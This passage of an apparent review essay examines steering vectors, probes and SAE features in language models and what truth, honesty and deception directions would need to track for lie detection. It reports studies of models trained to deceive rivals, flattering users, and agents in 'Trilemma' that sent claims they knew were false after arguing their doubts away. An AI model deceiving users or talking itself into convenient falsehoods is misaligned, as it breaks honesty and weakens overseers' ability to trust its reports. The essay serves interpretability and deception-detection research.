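In a further experiment with new topics and genres, the difference between steering with and without the random vector reached about 0.7 standard deviations for truthfulness and agreeableness, on prompts like those used to make the vectors. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to noisier classifier scores. But they divided the difference by the standard deviation, which noise increases, so noisier scores should not make the result larger.

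Their estimate of the size of the null space has a similar problem. Over 200 prompts, Llama's activations varied noticeably along only about 60 of 4,096 dimensions. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they have not shown that the dimensions with little variation are the ones the later layers ignore. In the earlier example with activations (a, b), b never varied on normal inputs but controlled the output. Also, if each prompt supplies one activation, 200 prompts can show variation along at most 199 dimensions.

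The mathematical point still holds, but these experiments don't show how different two effective steering vectors can be. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) provides better evidence. Using 36 sets of questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality, Braun made steering vectors for Llama 2 7B Chat from seven types of prompt. Vectors for the same behaviour pointed in different directions depending on the type of prompt, but they worked about equally well and tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours. Braun measured how much each vector changed the model's answers, so these similar results can't simply be due to vectors that did nothing.

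### Good readers that are bad writers

How well a vector reads a concept is weak evidence of how well it steers the model, and vice versa. We therefore cannot rely on reading performance to choose between equally good steering vectors.

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared a dozen methods for detecting concepts or steering towards them, using 500 concepts at each of four layers in two Gemma 2 models. A language model wrote texts with and without each concept, including misleading texts that used a related word in another sense. The detection score is the chance that a method gives a higher reading to a text with the concept than to one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. For steering, a language model judged whether each answer expressed the concept, followed the user's instruction and was fluent. The steering score combines these three judgements on a scale from 0 to 2, and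 is zero if the answer fails completely on any of them.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means vector | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1, a vector trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting a model, with no vector | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE feature that detects the concept best | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |
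| SAE feature labelled with the concept | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The linear probe and ReFT-r1 detect concepts equally well, but ReFT-r1 steers more than five times as well. Choosing the SAE feature that detects a concept best, instead of the one whose label matches the concept, greatly improves detection but slightly worsens steering. Many of these concepts are also easy to detect from word counts, without looking inside the model.

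A vector can be good for reading (telling texts apart) but bad for writing (changing the output when added to an activation). Suppose an activation has two numbers, both 1 for deceptive texts and −1 for honest ones, and the later layers use only the first. The vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) all distinguish the texts perfectly, but adding (0, 1) has no effect on the output. Real activations have thousands of numbers and plenty of this redundancy, so many vectors are good for reading. Most of them have no particular reason to be good for writing, which depends on how later layers respond to the change.

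*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) tested whether the logit lens can predict how well steering works. The logit lens applies the model's final output step to an activation from an earlier layer, and Billa counted how often this already gave the right next word. Across 24 simple concepts with two possible answers each, the best score at any layer predicted how far steering could raise the probability of the target word, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. Part of this correlation is trivial, because concepts that score zero also can't be steered. Among the remaining concepts, the correlation was only about 0.5 in two of the smaller models, although it stayed above 0.8 in the larger ones.

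Billa also trained probes that were over 93% accurate at every layer of Gemma 2 2B, but steering in the early layers had no effect. In a separate demonstration, adding a vector for "Paris" at layer 22 made the model continue "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France", while adding it at layer 13 made no difference. These results suggest that a direction steers when it points towards the right output word, which also fits the weak steering of the mathematical concept vectors. This is a reason to doubt that steerability is a sign of a concept, but Billa tested only single-token answers, where the behaviour is just producing a word.

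*Steerable but Not Decodable* reports the opposite gap in function vectors, which make a model perform a task such as giving antonyms. Some of these vectors steered with over 90% accuracy even though the logit lens turned them into incoherent lists of words. A small neural-network probe could recover the answer in five of ten such cases, but no decoder the researchers tried could recover it in the other five. A vector therefore doesn't have to point towards the output word to steer the model. The paper's explanation is that these vectors encode instructions for a computation rather than its answer. If so, we shouldn't expect to find the answer in them, just as we wouldn't expect to find the word "cold" in the instruction "give the opposite".

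### Checking steering vectors against SAE features

Another way to choose among steering vectors is to compare them with directions found by a different method. *Behavior Is Not Representation*, a 2026 workshop paper by Shukla, proposes doing this with structural specificity testing. An SAE can break a vector down into a mixture of the SAE's features. If a steering vector for encryption represents encryption, the SAE feature for encryption should be one of the largest parts of the mixture, and it should appear there more often than chance would predict. Picking 20 features at random from 16,384 would include the right one 0.12% of the time.

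Shukla made steering vectors for 950 concepts, using four methods at five layers of Gemma 2 2B. The right SAE feature was among the top 20 matches at most 0.4% of the time, and none of the 20 combinations of method and layer did significantly better than chance. Some vectors did match SAE features, but mostly features for formatting and syntax. The vectors with the largest effects on behaviour, which Shukla trained by gradient descent, were nearly perpendicular to the features for their concepts.

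This result is strong evidence against the steering vectors only if SAE features are the model's concepts, and the table above gives a reason to doubt that they are. In AxBench, labelled SAE features were much worse at detecting concepts than difference-in-means vectors, so Shukla may be judging good vectors by a bad standard. One concept may also be spread over several features. SAEs are trained to reconstruct whole activations, whereas many steering vectors are differences between activations, which an SAE may decompose poorly.

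The test shows that steering vectors and labelled SAE features can't both reliably identify a single direction for each concept. It also improves on the usual comparison with random vectors, because it requires a vector to match its own concept and not just have some effect. Researchers could keep this requirement and replace the SAE features with something better, such as readings on texts where either the concept or what usually accompanies it appears without the other.

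### The same vector on different inputs

A steering vector that works on average may have no effect on some inputs and the opposite of the intended effect on others. Braun found that steering was more reliable when the differences between the paired activations used to make the vector pointed in similar directions, and when the two groups of activations were well separated along the vector. Braun suggests that steering is unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

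*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation, in which concepts are still directions but overlap. Suppose the ideal change for one input is (1, 0). The vectors (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5) are equally close to it, each with a cosine similarity of 0.89. But if the second number belongs to a competing concept, one vector may help the target concept appear and the other may suppress it. Which one helps can differ from input to input, and Gao and colleagues argue that we can't predict it from the steering vector alone.

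On this view, the part of a steering vector perpendicular to the ideal change often matters. This seems to contradict Venkatesh and Kurapath, but a random vector is nearly perpendicular to any given direction, so it would almost always leave out a competing concept that a vector made from real text might well include.

The effect of a vector can even reverse from one question to another. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, made a steering vector for Gemma 3 4B by subtracting activations for wrong answers from activations for correct ones. The vector strengthened the model's preference for the correct answer on questions where it already preferred that answer, but favoured the wrong answer on questions where the model preferred the wrong one.

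Suppose a vector doubles the odds of whichever of two answers the model gives the higher probability. If the model gives the correct answer a probability of 60%, steering raises it to 75%, but if it starts at 40%, steering lowers it to 25%. On a test where the model is usually right, this vector would look like a correctness vector. Yu and colleagues found that probes could be misleading in the same way. They trained probes only on pairs of wrong answers, to pick the one to which the model gave the higher probability. On two of the three sets of questions, these probes selected correct answers more often than a baseline that used the average log-probability of each answer's tokens.

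A vector's direction also depends on the questions used to make it. Yu and colleagues always subtracted wrong from correct. But when they plotted the vectors along their main axes of variation, those from questions on which the model preferred the correct answer pointed in nearly the opposite direction to those from questions on which it preferred the wrong one. The label "correct minus wrong" therefore does not determine even roughly which way a vector points.

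Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, measured how consistent the effects of SAE features are. They removed each feature from Gemma 2 2B's activations in many contexts and recorded how all the logits changed each time. If a feature worked like a simple steering vector, these changes would point in about the same direction. The researchers tested this on features they had selected as relevant to which country a city is in. Of the 10,632 with enough data, only 25 had changes that pointed in about the same direction. About a fifth had effects that varied within a small number of dimensions or followed another simple low-dimensional pattern.

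The researchers also studied 239 selections of features that were active during tasks such as copying a word or applying a rule from the prompt. Only three had a consistent direction of effect. Yet removing nine of these features together reduced accuracy on one task from 100% to 18%, while removing nine similarly active features reduced it to only 94% on average. Features can matter to a task without having a consistent direction of effect because, for example, one that helps the model copy a word should make "apple" more likely in one context and "car" more likely in another.

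These figures probably understate how consistent the features are. The comparison covers every logit, so unrelated changes make a feature look less consistent. If removing a feature lowers "France" by 1 in two contexts, but also lowers "cheese" by 2 in one and "Europe" by 2 in the other, the two effects have a cosine of only 0.2, even though the effect on "France" is identical. The selection method also chose 12,900 features in one SAE for a single fact about cities, and many of these may have had little to do with countries.

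### Can a subspace be the vehicle?

Someone who thinks steering reveals representations can drop the claim that each concept has exactly one direction. A concept might instead be represented by a subspace, such as a plane, or by a family of directions that function alike in the model. Braun's seven types of prompt might have produced seven directions from one such family. The nearly perpendicular function vectors that Opiełka and colleagues found for different question formats might all lie in a larger subspace for the same relation.

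In *Aggregate and conquer*, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) developed a method that allows for this. They train a nonlinear classifier at each layer and find the directions in which a small change to the activation most affects its prediction. They can then detect the concept by combining readings along several of these directions from all the layers. To steer, they add one vector at each layer. On a test of detecting hallucinations in texts, their best combination of layers reached 84.6% accuracy, compared with 82.0% for their best single layer and 71.0% for logistic regression on its best layer. They also steered towards some concepts that earlier methods had failed on.

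*Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) reports that hundreds of concepts that had seemed impossible to steer became steerable after small changes to which tokens and layers the researchers used to make the vectors. When steering fails, the researchers may just have made a bad vector. But the more ways of making a vector we try, the more likely we are to find one that produces the behaviour for reasons unrelated to the concept.

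Moving from a direction to a subspace also makes the claim easier to satisfy. Any subspace that contains one effective steering vector can be used to steer, and the whole activation space can be used to steer towards anything. Defenders therefore need a reason to choose a particular subspace, and *Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment* shows why successful steering can't be that reason. The researchers asked three models to check arithmetic and searched for a subspace that could turn incorrect answers into correct ones. They found one, but on new problems a probe on that subspace predicted the right answer no better than chance, while it predicted the model's answer perfectly. The paper concludes that the subspace encoded the model's prediction rather than arithmetic truth.

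Defenders can better narrow the choice by using natural activations. In the earlier model, both numbers are 1 for deceptive texts and −1 for honest ones, and only the first affects the output. Adding (2, 0) or (2, 2) to an honest activation therefore has the same effect on the output. But (2, 2) moves the activation from (−1, −1) to (1, 1), which deceptive texts produce, while (2, 0) moves it to (1, −1), which no text produces. This is a good reason to prefer (2, 2), and steering alone could not have provided it. Defenders still need texts that separate deception from its close correlates.

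This reply answers the null-space argument, at least when a model's activations vary in few enough ways. But then the evidence for what a direction represents comes mainly from the choice of texts, as it did for the emotion vectors.

### Which accounts does this hurt?

The evidence counts most against the view that decodability and a steering effect are enough for v to represent a concept. Decoding and steering can each succeed with many different vectors. Even when one vector works for both, one part of it may make decoding possible while another produces the steering effect, as in the (a, b) example. A defender of the view could claim instead that the model represents the concept somewhere in the space these vectors span, but that is much weaker than claiming that v represents it.

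The null-space argument leaves informational accounts largely unaffected, because they don't rely on steering as evidence for content. Their proponents do have to accept that many directions carry nearly the same information, just as several clocks can show the same time. This is a problem only for someone who insists that the content has a single vehicle.

Use-based accounts can even benefit, because if a component of a vector never affects the output, the model doesn't use it, so it isn't part of the vehicle. The second number in (1, 5) can then be ignored for a reason that doesn't depend on a researcher's preference. The reversals that Yu and colleagues found are more troubling for these accounts. A vector that strengthens both right and wrong answers doesn't function as a sign of correctness, although it may function as a sign of something else, such as which answer the model favours.

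On the purpose-relative view, whether the choice of vector matters depends on its use. Any of these vectors will do for someone who only wants more formal writing, but someone who wants a detector can't use just any of them.

If conceptual-role accounts are right, we should expect some of the inconsistency. Adding a "dog" direction should make a model more likely to write "barks" when the question is about sounds and "four" when it is about legs. A direction that changed the same logits by the same amounts in every context would seem more like a way to promote certain words than a concept. The 25 features with the most consistent effects in Hoang and colleagues' study may therefore be rather poor candidates for concepts, even if they are ideal steering vectors.

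## What it would take to represent truth and honesty

A model that tells a user something false may be mistaken or dishonest. As *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines the terms, speakers are truthful if their statements are correct, and honest if their statements match their own beliefs. Someone who gives a friend last year's train times in good faith is honest but not truthful. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) adds that people can be dishonest without saying anything false, or even anything they disbelieve. A seller who answers a question about a car's brakes by praising its new tyres may be dishonest in this way.

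To judge a model's honesty, we need a direction that marks what the model takes to be true, whether or not it is true. We call this a "truth direction". If a model wrongly takes Sydney to be the capital of Australia, its truth direction should be active for "Sydney is the capital of Australia". *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) points out that honesty has no operational definition when researchers can't tell what, if anything, a model takes to be true.

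An honesty direction has to represent whether what the model asserts matches what it takes to be true, so it exists only if some layer compares the two. A model that writes a villain's speech may take every sentence in it to be false, but it isn't being dishonest, because it asserts none of them. If the model is nearly always honest in the data, a direction for what it asserts will look like a direction for what it takes to be true, because the two nearly always match.

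### What else a truth direction might track

Truth tends to go with what most people believe, as well as with what the model is about to say. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes the notion of truth that models encode as consistency with the majority of their training examples, and the majority can be wrong. But there is some evidence that models represent truth and common belief separately. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) trained one probe on true and false statements and another on what people of a past era did and did not believe. The two probes' directions were nearly perpendicular.

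A direction might also track how likely the text is, as Marks and Tegmark's likely/unlikely vector did, or what the prompt asks for. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that merely asking the model to judge whether a statement is correct can change the direction a probe learns. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) reports that many existing probes fail to reliably flag the falsehoods a model produces when a prompt asks it to play someone with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist.

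Finally, a direction might depend on whether a sentence is affirmative, a problem that shaped much of the early work. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, searched for truth without labels. They answered each question both "yes" and "no", and looked for a direction that gave one answer a probability near 1 and the other a probability near 0. This method was right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, showed that it generalised badly, as did a method that used labels. One probe trained with labels classified 83% of scientific statements correctly, but only 41% of negated ones such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Marks and Tegmark looked for directions that also worked on negated and compound statements,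 but found that affirmative and negated statements about cities could have different truth directions. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained this with two directions, one for truth in general and one that reverses when a statement is negated. Their classifier distinguished simple true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy.

### Four criteria for a belief

After their negative results, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, proposed four criteria for counting an internal state as belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each to a greater or lesser degree.

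Accuracy requires the readings to be mostly right on questions where we expect the model to know the answer, because true beliefs should help explain why the model performs well. Someone interpreting an unknown language similarly assumes that its speakers are right about whether it is raining, but not about monetary policy. However, researchers can test accuracy only on settled facts, which are also widely accepted and easy to look up.

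Coherence requires the readings to be consistent with one another. "The cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same reading as "The dog is to the left of the cup", and a statement and its negation should get opposite readings. The readings should also extend to compound statements.

A direction can be accurate without being coherent. Suppose a model produces these activations, where the first number depends only on truth and the second reverses for negated statements:

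| Statement | Activation |
|---|---|
| Paris is in France | (1, 2) |
| Paris is in Spain | (−1, −2) |
| Paris is not in Spain | (1, −2) |
| Paris is not in France | (−1, 2) |

The difference-in-means vector for the two affirmative statements is (2, 4), which classifies both correctly. But it misclassifies both negated statements, because its dot product is 2 − 8 = −6 with the activation for "Paris is not in Spain" and −2 + 8 = 6 with the activation for "Paris is not in France". The same calculation on all four statements gives (2, 0), which classifies them all correctly.

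Coherence alone isn't enough to represent truth either. If Napoleon had won at Waterloo, exactly one of "Napoleon won" and "Napoleon did not win" would still be true. A direction that tracked what is true in that imagined world would therefore pass Burns and colleagues' consistency test.

Uniformity requires the same direction to work for cities, arithmetic, medicine and every other subject. Use requires the state to affect what the model writes in the way a belief would. In one of Herrmann and Levinstein's examples, a model advises someone going out in the rain who can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers push the model's activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, it should recommend the newspaper instead of the umbrella. This is a better test than asking the model whether the sentence is true, because a vector that only made the word "false"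 more likely would not change the advice.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found directions that do well on uniformity but may fail on use. They trained probes on several kinds of truth together, from definitions and facts to fiction and ethics, and on several kinds of lying. The best direction was at least 85% accurate on every kind. But when they steered a smaller Llama model along a general direction found the same way, the odds of correct answers over incorrect ones fell by about 7%. Steering along directions specific to one kind of data raised the odds by about 5% on average.

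These effects are small, and the test used only factual questions, so the model might still use the general direction elsewhere. But the general direction might also be a sum of the narrower ones, as Ying and colleagues suggest. A probe could then read the general direction in every domain even if the model only uses the narrower ones.

Failing to meet the uniformity requirement is less serious than failing to meet the use requirement. Herrmann and Levinstein describe uniformity as a pragmatic requirement, one that makes a representation useful to the people who study the model. A model with one truth direction for cities and another for numbers could still have beliefs about both, but researchers would find it harder to read its beliefs about a new subject.

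Judged by steering alone, a direction can also appear to meet the use criterion when it partly tracks something else. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) derived one vector from a model's judgements of whether statements were true and another from its judgements of whether arguments were valid. The average cosine between the two was 0.53 to 0.64, and steering with either one could reverse the other kind of judgement. The "truth" vector may therefore represent something like general approval, or it may represent truth and the models may reason badly with it, as people do when they accept an invalid argument because they like the conclusion. Without steering, one of these models recognised every valid argument with a true conclusion, but only 61% of valid arguments with a false one.

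### The facts or the model's own judgement?

Researchers usually label training examples by whether they are true, not by whether the model judges them to be true. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, examined whether the resulting directions follow the facts or the model's judgement. Four models answered each question several times, and Lu kept one correct and one incorrect answer. Each model then judged whether its answers were correct. The two possibilities can be distinguished by comparing correct answers that the model rejects with incorrect answers that it endorses. A direction that follows the facts should give higher readings for the correct answers, while one that follows the model's judgement should do the reverse.

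Lu made difference-in-means vectors from correct and incorrect answers to maths questions and tested them on film trivia, then made vectors from film trivia and tested them on maths. Across all eight comparisons, the vectors ranked a random incorrect answer that the model endorsed above a random correct answer that it rejected between 57% and 87% of the time. Lu computed the vectors from activations at the end of each answer, before the model had to judge it.

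Lu presents this as a warning to anyone who wants to detect correct answers. It is good news for detecting dishonesty, because a truth direction should track what the model takes to be true even when the model is wrong. But it does not establish that the direction tracks belief. As Lu notes, a model might endorse an answer because it is familiar, fluent, or consistent with what the model has already written. The model's "yes" is also just another output, and if the model were dishonest about its own answers, the labels would be wrong too.

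Ying and colleagues tried to separate what models say from what they believe by studying flattery. They asked a model a question without any context, then asked it again on behalf of a user who claimed expertise in the subject and preferred a different answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted this as a lie. Probes trained on ordinary truths and falsehoods hardly detected these lies. But the model may not have been lying. A person who hears that a mathematician disagrees with them about algebra may change their mind, and if the model did the same, its activation along a truth direction should change too. To show that the model is only flattering the user, researchers would need evidence that it still relies on its original answer, for instance when it writes a program that nobody will compare with the user's opinion.

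### When the truth is also the prescribed answer

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a game to study what a truth probe learns when the model is supposed to tell the truth in all the training data. The prompt gives the model a secret value, 0 or 1. A user then says they are an ally or a rival and asks for the value. The model should tell allies the truth and rivals the opposite. It answers with a letter, using a code that changes every time, so no letter consistently goes with the truth.

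| User | Secret value | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

In conversations with allies, the secret value and the prescribed answer are always the same, which Jayabahu calls perfect aliasing. A truth probe trained only on these conversations would have the same labels as a probe for the prescribed answer. With rivals, the two are opposite. Jayabahu scores probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a higher reading to a random case where the secret value is 1 than to a random case where it is 0. Guessing scores 0.5. With rivals, a probe that follows the secret value scores 1, and one that follows the prescribed answer scores 0.

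Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B by rewarding it for playing the game well, until it gave rivals the wrong value every time. At the final layer, probes trained on conversations with allies scored an average of 0.006 on conversations with rivals. Probes trained on both kinds of conversation, with the secret value as the label, scored 1.000 on the same activations. The first probes' low score therefore didn't mean that the model had hidden the truth or stopped representing it. The information was still there, and those probes had learned something else. The second probes also had about twice as many training examples, so we can't say exactly how much of the improvement came from separating the two labels.

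Up to layer 16 of 42, the first probes read the secret value correctly even with rivals. They reversed only in later layers, where we would expect the model to be preparing its answer, so they may have followed either the prescribed answer or the answer the model was about to give. With rivals, these two answers were always the same.

Two other models, one Llama and one Mistral, never learned the game properly and gave rivals the same answer whatever the secret value was. Their probes, trained only on allies, scored 0.815 and 0.969 with rivals. A probe for the prescribed answer would have scored near 0, and a probe for the model's own answer would have scored about 0.5 because that answer never varied. These probes therefore mostly tracked the secret value. The same procedure can produce a truth probe in one model and an answer probe in another, and a researcher can't tell which one they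 have from the conversations with allies.

In a second experiment, Jayabahu gave Llama 3.1 8B instructions to deceive rivals, worded 14 different ways, and compared probes retrained for each wording with a single frozen probe. With rivals, the retrained probes scored from 0.080 to 1.000, as if some wordings had reversed the model's representation of the truth. The frozen probe never scored below 0.875. For one wording, both probes scored perfectly on new conversations with allies, but with rivals the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986. Both were applied to the same activations, so the difference came entirely from the probes.

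Frozen probes can also mislead. In a harder version of the game, the model had to work out the value by comparing the lengths of two queues. Probes frozen from the simpler game scored as low as 0.282, while retrained probes reached 1.000. This version also addresses the worry that a probe might just read a copy of the prompt. By layer 4, probes could read a value stated in the prompt, but in one Gemma model they could not read the value the model had to work out until after layer 16.

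Choosing between the probes by their steering effects would have favoured the less accurate one. Jayabahu steered a model instructed to deceive rivals, using both kinds of direction, and measured how often it told rivals the truth when the secret value was 1. With the direction from allies only, this varied from 16 to 93% depending on the steering strength. With the direction from both groups, which read the truth much better, it varied only from 37 to 52%. Even that effect may have been only a push towards answering "1", since the model never told the truth when the value was 0.

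Jayabahu recommends training truth probes on both honest and deceptive conversations where labelled examples exist, and reporting the results of frozen and retrained probes side by side. The words or letters of the answer should vary independently of its meaning. Researchers should report the model's deception rate separately for each true value, since a model that always gives rivals the same answer will seem to deceive them half the time. They should also state how uncertain each score is and check that they read equivalent token positions in different models.

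The first recommendation is the hardest to follow, because if nobody has caught a model lying, researchers monitoring it have no labelled lies to train on. The game shows only that the value is readable, not that the model believes it.

### Directions from instructions to be honest

When researchers make an honesty direction from instructions to be honest or to lie, as in Wehner and colleagues' example, the labels record whether the prompt asked for honesty, which may differ from whether the model was honest. Jayabahu gives a formula for how often the two agree. If both instructions are equally common, and the model lies in a share h of cases when told to be honest and a share d when told to lie, the labels agree in a share ½[(1 − h) + d] of cases. For Llama 3.1 8B, h was 0.118 and d was 0.688, so the labels agreed in 78.5% of cases. Gemma 2 9B obeyed both instructions every time, so they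 agreed in 100%. Perfect obedience makes it impossible to distinguish the instruction from the lying, even though it may seem to provide the cleanest data.

Some researchers insert replies instead of letting the model answer. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, for example, inserted true statements. Jayabahu inserted replies that didn't mention the secret value, so none of them could be a lie. Probes still distinguished the two instructions, with scores of 0.66 to 0.95 on new games and new wordings. A good score on this kind of data is therefore no evidence that a probe detects lies.

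The probes learned more than particular words. Jayabahu wrote five pairs of instructions. Four used contrasts such as "truth" and "falsehood", while the fifth only stated which value to report. At layer 8, probes trained on the first four pairs did no better than guessing on the fifth. But at layers 24 and 32, probes trained on any four pairs scored at least 0.974 on the one left out. This is good evidence that the model represents what the instruction asks for, however it is worded.

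We can test whether the same direction tracks the model's own honesty by looking at cases where the model disobeys. Jayabahu used prompts that told the model to lie and checked whether the probes' readings differed between when it lied and when it told the truth. Only two of the five wordings left out of training had enough examples of both. At the final layer, the scores were 0.607 for one wording and 0.080 for the other, so the difference in readings reversed between them. These directions therefore seem to encode the instruction, and we couldn't rely on them to tell whether the model followed it.

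This matters because instructions to be honest don't always work. In *Trilemma* (2026), AI agents had to choose between honesty, keeping a secret and completing a task, and a paragraph asking for honesty was not enough to resolve the conflict. In the main experiment, 20 agents acknowledged in their reasoning that a claim was false and sent it anyway. Eighteen of them first argued their doubts away, and 12 of these ended up treating the claim as true. If those 12 really believed the claim when they sent it, they were honest by the definition above. Yet most of us would hesitate to call people honest if they had talked themselves into a convenient falsehood. A direction that tracks only whether an assertion matches the model's belief at the moment of speaking would miss this self-persuasion.

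Researchers can avoid the problem with instructions by deriving the direction from the model's behavior. *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026) computed a difference-in-means vector from an agent's honest and deceptive runs. Steering with it made the agent clearly more honest overall, but only 35 of the 48 runs that had been honest without steering stayed honest. An honesty direction should not make honest runs dishonest, although some of these runs might have changed by chance if repeated without steering.

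The choice of test also matters. In *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025) steered across many layers and improved honesty in six of seven models. Their benchmark scores honesty separately from knowledge, so greater knowledge alone can't explain the improvement. But the vector could still have worked by stopping a prompt's reasons for lying from affecting the models' answers.

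### Tests that would separate them

To find out what an honesty direction carries, researchers need cases in which the instruction, the model's honesty and the truth of the answer come apart. Suppose a model takes Sydney to be the capital of Australia but is right about France:

| Case | Told to be honest? | Honest? | Answer true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told to lie, says that Paris is the capital of France | No | Yes | Yes |
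| Told to lie, says that Lyon is the capital of France | No | No | No |
| Told to lie, says that Canberra is the capital of Australia | No | No | Yes |
| Told to be honest, says that Sydney is the capital of Australia | Yes | Yes | No |
| Told to be honest, says that its program works after seeing it fail | Yes | No | No |

A direction for the instruction should follow the second column, a direction for the model's honesty the third, and a direction for correct answers the fourth. Filling in the third column requires independent evidence of what the model takes to be true. Researchers could ask the model the question in several neutral ways and check that it acts on the same answer, for instance when it books a flight to the capital. They could also train a model to have a known hidden belief, as *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) does.

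None of these cases tests whether the model has the concept of honesty, which it could have even while lying. A test of the concept should have the model read about other people. One witness might give a wrong date by mistake, and another might give the same date as a lie. A direction for the concept should distinguish the two witnesses even though their words are identical. Adding the direction while the model reads the second witness's statement should make the model predict that this witness will write the same date in a private diary, as an honest witness would. There is no reason to expect either result from a direction that only tracks the model's own honesty.

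The third case, in which the model was told to lie and accidentally told the truth, can be used to test whether a steering direction represents the model's own honesty. Adding an honesty direction should change the answer from "Canberra" to "Sydney", which is false but is what the model believes. A vector that promotes correct answers would leave "Canberra" in place. A vector that only cancels the instruction to lie would also produce "Sydney", but it should have no effect in the last case, where the prompt already asks for honesty. An honesty direction should make the model admit in that case that its program failed.

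## What it would take to represent deception

Honesty depends on what speakers say and believe, while deception also depends on what they are trying to make someone else believe. We use "deceive" to mean asserting or implying something one takes to be false in order to make someone believe it. This includes failed attempts, because a monitor should catch a model that tries to mislead a user even if the user knows better. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) uses a narrower definition, which counts an act as deception only if the target has a false belief.

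### The parts of deception

A direction that represented a model's own deception would have to depend on four things:

- what the model takes to be true
- what its words assert or imply
- what the listener is likely to believe as a result
- whether the model chose those words in order to produce that belief

An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) shows why "imply" belongs in the definition. John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers that Valentino has been ill for two weeks. This is true, but she had a date with him the night before. Mary hasn't lied, because she believes what she said, but she is trying to deceive John. A probe that only checked statements against the facts would miss Mary's deception, as well as a liar who tells the truth by accident.

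The table compares deception with things that resemble it.

| Case | Takes the claim to be false? | Asserts or implies it? | Wants the listener to believe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Misleading with a true statement | Yes | Yes, by implying it | Yes |
| Honest error | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sarcasm | Yes | No | No |
| Fiction or role-play that the listener recognises | Yes | No | No |
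| Accurate report of someone else's fraud | No | Yes | Yes |

Wording alone can't separate these cases. The encyclopedia describes a man without a girlfriend whose friend suspects that he is secretly dating someone. The man says "Yeah, right, I have a girlfriend" in an ironic tone, hoping the friend will conclude that he has one. A probe that had learned not to flag sarcasm would miss this deception.

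Intention is the hardest part to establish. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) borrow a scale of deception from research on animals. A stick insect deceives predators passively, through the shape of its body. A dog that whines at the door when it doesn't need to go out may have learned only that whining leads to playing in the garden. A poker player bluffs because of what the other player will think. Only the poker player clearly meets our definition. Smith and colleagues suggest that a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users called Alice is more like the dog, since it probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything in particular.

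We can tell the dog from the poker player by changing what the listener believes or does. A dog that keeps whining at an owner who is clearly sceptical has probably learned a fixed response. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* uses a similar test in a game where an attacker will hold back if a defender stands its ground. A weak defender that stands its ground intends to keep the attacker away, because it would retreat if the attacker were certain to hold back anyway.

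Clear examples of deception by language models are hard to find. Smith and colleagues discuss a prompt from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, in which the model plays a secret service agent who is hiding an incident from the President. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that everything was secure, but it also described its posture and expression, as a novelist might. MASK would count this as dishonest, but if the model was writing fiction, it wasn't deceiving anyone. Another prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from a different company, and Smith and colleagues found it very difficult to make Gemini drop this identity. They suggest that the prompt changed what the model took to be true, in which case its claim to be Qwen was an honest mistake.

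Some researchers avoid the problem of intention by looking for known falsehoods, which are statements the model believes are false. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026, *Telling FIBS*) accept three kinds of evidence that a model believes something: the conversation clearly supports it, the model says it when nothing pressures it to say otherwise, or the model could only have done well in training by learning it. Smith and colleagues think a detector for known falsehoods could also catch strategic deception, for example by checking the model's answers to follow-up questions. The detector would need those questions to catch Mary, because her first answer contains no falsehood.

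### How researchers train deception probes

The best-known deception probe comes from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025). *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how it was trained. The model is instructed to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person making statements about the world. The researchers then insert the same reply after either instruction, such as a fact about blue whales. They leave out the last five tokens, so the training data include activations from "The blue whale is the" but not from the words that make the statement true or false. They then use logistic regression to predict from the activations which instruction the model received.

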